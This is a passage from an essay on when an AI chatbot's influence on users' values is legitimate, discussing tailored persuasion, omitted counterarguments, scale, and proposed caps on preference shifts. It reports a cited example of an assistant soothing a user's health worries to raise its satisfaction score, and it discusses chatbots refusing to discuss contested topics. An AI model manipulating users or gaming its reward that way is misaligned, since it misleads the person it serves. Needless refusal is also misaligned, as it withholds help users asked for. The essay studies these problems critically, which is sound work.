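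The method may not work very well, though that doesn't make manipulation acceptable. In the same study, neutral, balanced arguments were more successful with every personality type. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that an extrovert chatbot and an introvert one were equally persuasive whatever the user's personality, although the study varied the chatbot's manner rather than its arguments.

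Other kinds of tailoring are harmless. The chatbot can use simpler words or respond to a worry Anna has mentioned. Gârbacea similarly accepts personalised style and level of detail, but on value-laden topics requires transparency, user control and a chance to contest the system's assumptions. The evidence doesn't show what to do if Anna knowingly asks for whatever arguments work best on someone like her. The influence would be visible, but the chatbot would still be choosing arguments for their effect.

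#### Leaving out the strongest counterargument

Suppose the chatbot favours legalisation and doesn't mention that some patients might choose to die because they feel they are a burden. Anna could end up with a badly distorted picture even if everything it says is true. People tolerate such omissions from a barrister because another barrister will speak next, but Anna hears only from the chatbot. If she asked for help making up her mind, the omission is impermissible on both readings.

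If she asked for the best case for one side, perhaps to prepare for a debate, she knows that the answer leaves out counterarguments and can look for them. People disagree about which counterargument is strongest, so one workable check would be to ask informed opponents of legalisation whether the answer includes what they consider their main argument.

#### Giving millions of users the same case

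A bestselling book can make the same case to millions of people, and this isn't generally considered manipulation. On the process-only reading of these norms, an aligned system may likewise have ten million conversations if each one is acceptable on its own.

On the source-sensitive reading, scale matters. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If a chatbot made the same case to ten million undecided people and persuaded one in a hundred, 100,000 people would have changed their minds because of one set of arguments, and they would share any mistakes and omissions in it. Rival newspapers tend to make different mistakes, which gives readers some chance of noticing them.

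The older norms don't settle how much reach is too much. European and American judges disagreed about whether the law may limit wealthy groups' political messages, and none of them considered a speaker that could hold millions of separate conversations at once.

### Which later changes should count

Suppose support for assisted dying rises after 2022, and conversations with a chatbot caused part of the rise. The chatbot's developers have to decide whether to update the values it acts on. They could exclude all change that the chatbot caused, accept change that came about through a permitted process, or cap the chatbot's total influence.

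#### Excluding all AI-caused change

Excluding all AI-caused value change gives the strongest protection against an AI that meets its target by changing that target. Carroll and colleagues examine such a rule, which requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

To apply the rule, developers would also need to know how opinion would have changed without the AI, which nobody knows. It will be hard to find a comparison group once most people use chatbots. Influence also spreads from person to person. Anna might persuade her brother, who has never used a chatbot, with an argument she learned from one. And if Anna changed her mind for excellent reasons, excluding the change would violate the openness to revision that the snapshot is supposed to contain.

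#### Accepting change by a permitted process

Accepting change that came about by a permitted process respects that openness. The process would be permitted if the AI gave honest reasons, made clear its aim and who controlled it, and left people able to object and hear the other side. People being happy with the result would not be enough.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead of helping her eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. Her contentment wouldn't make the change legitimate, because the assistant soothed her to raise its score and gave her no good reason to stop worrying.

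The rule is hard to apply because an opinion poll can show that views have changed but not how. Ashton and Franklin argue that even knowing all the causes of a change isn't enough to tell whether it was welcome without also knowing what people wanted for themselves. Auditors would have to examine samples of conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and ask people what they had understood and agreed to. The auditors would also have to be independent, since an AI or its developer could gain from a lenient verdict.

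One possible test is to count a change only if it survives a strong opposing case from an independent source. That would exclude many changes that depended on a hidden omission. It would work less well on someone whom the AI had taught to distrust every other source, so auditors would still need to read the conversations.

#### Capping total influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far an AI may move a person's preferences, whatever method it uses. At each step, the developers estimate the distance between the person's preferences with the AI and the preferences the person would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The AI then has to satisfy two conditions:

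distance at every step ≤ step limit

sum of the distances at all steps ≤ total budget

In an invented example, the step limit is 0.02 and the budget is 0.05. The chatbot shifts Anna by 0.02 in each of three conversations, and she drifts back to her baseline after each one. Each shift is within the step limit, but they total 0.06, which exceeds the budget. The budget therefore rules out a series of small shifts that the step limit would allow.

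The formula adds up Anna's distance from the baseline at each step, not her new movements. If the chatbot shifted her by 0.02 once and she stayed there for three steps, the total would also be 0.06. If the three shifts built on each other, she would be 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.06 from the baseline, and the chatbot would break the step limit at the second shift. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the budget than a passing one of the same size, even though a good argument ought to have a lasting effect.

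A bigger weakness is that the cap doesn't distinguish good argument from manipulation. It would allow a lie that moved Anna by 0.01 in one step and block a sound argument that moved her by 0.03. Kanwal and Tran combine the cap with other conditions, one of which forbids the AI to increase the expected error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That would rule out many lies, but they apply it only to factual errors, so it wouldn't rule out a chatbot making Anna feel guilty or mentioning only the moral considerations on one side.

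How much of its budget a chatbot uses also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than minimal intervention. If the baseline for Anna were a conversation with a fair-minded human adviser, a chatbot would use none of its budget if it changed her views exactly as that adviser would have. The cap would then restrict good arguments less, but developers would first have to decide what a fair-minded adviser would say about assisted dying.

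Limits on individual shifts can also miss an effect on the public. A shift of 0.01 in each of ten million people would stay within Anna's limits, even if all the shifts favoured the same side. Developers could add a limit on the average shift across all users. Any such limit would probably work better as an alarm than as a test of legitimacy. If it were exceeded, auditors would investigate how the change had happened and could accept it if the process had been sound.

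### The cost of avoiding all influence

A developer who avoided these difficulties by building an AI that never influences anyone's values would reduce one of Ammann's two risks, illegitimate change, but increase the other, blocking legitimate change. Teachers and therapists are useful partly because they change people. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that holds to the preferences its user Charlie had at the start. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them.

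Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing influence only when every version of the person, before and after the change, prefers the result to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This gives each version a veto, so the AI would often have to do nothing if, for example, Anna's present self and a future self with firm views disagreed about which conversation was best.

Doing nothing can also go against what people want. Ashton and Franklin point out that a system that prevents someone from changing in a way they wish may trap them with preferences they don't want. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

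The same can happen to a whole public. If chatbots had existed before the 1990s, when American leaders were hostile to gay people, and had declined to give the other side for fear of influencing anyone, they would have helped keep opinion where it was. Many people who later changed their minds might have been glad of the chance to do so sooner.

This example supports giving full answers to people who ask. If the chatbot refuses to discuss assisted dying, Anna will still make up her mind, perhaps from what she hears from her family, her church or a campaign's advertisements, and she may never hear the arguments she asked for. The example doesn't justify an AI that pushes people towards the views it expects later generations to hold, since its prediction could easily be wrong.
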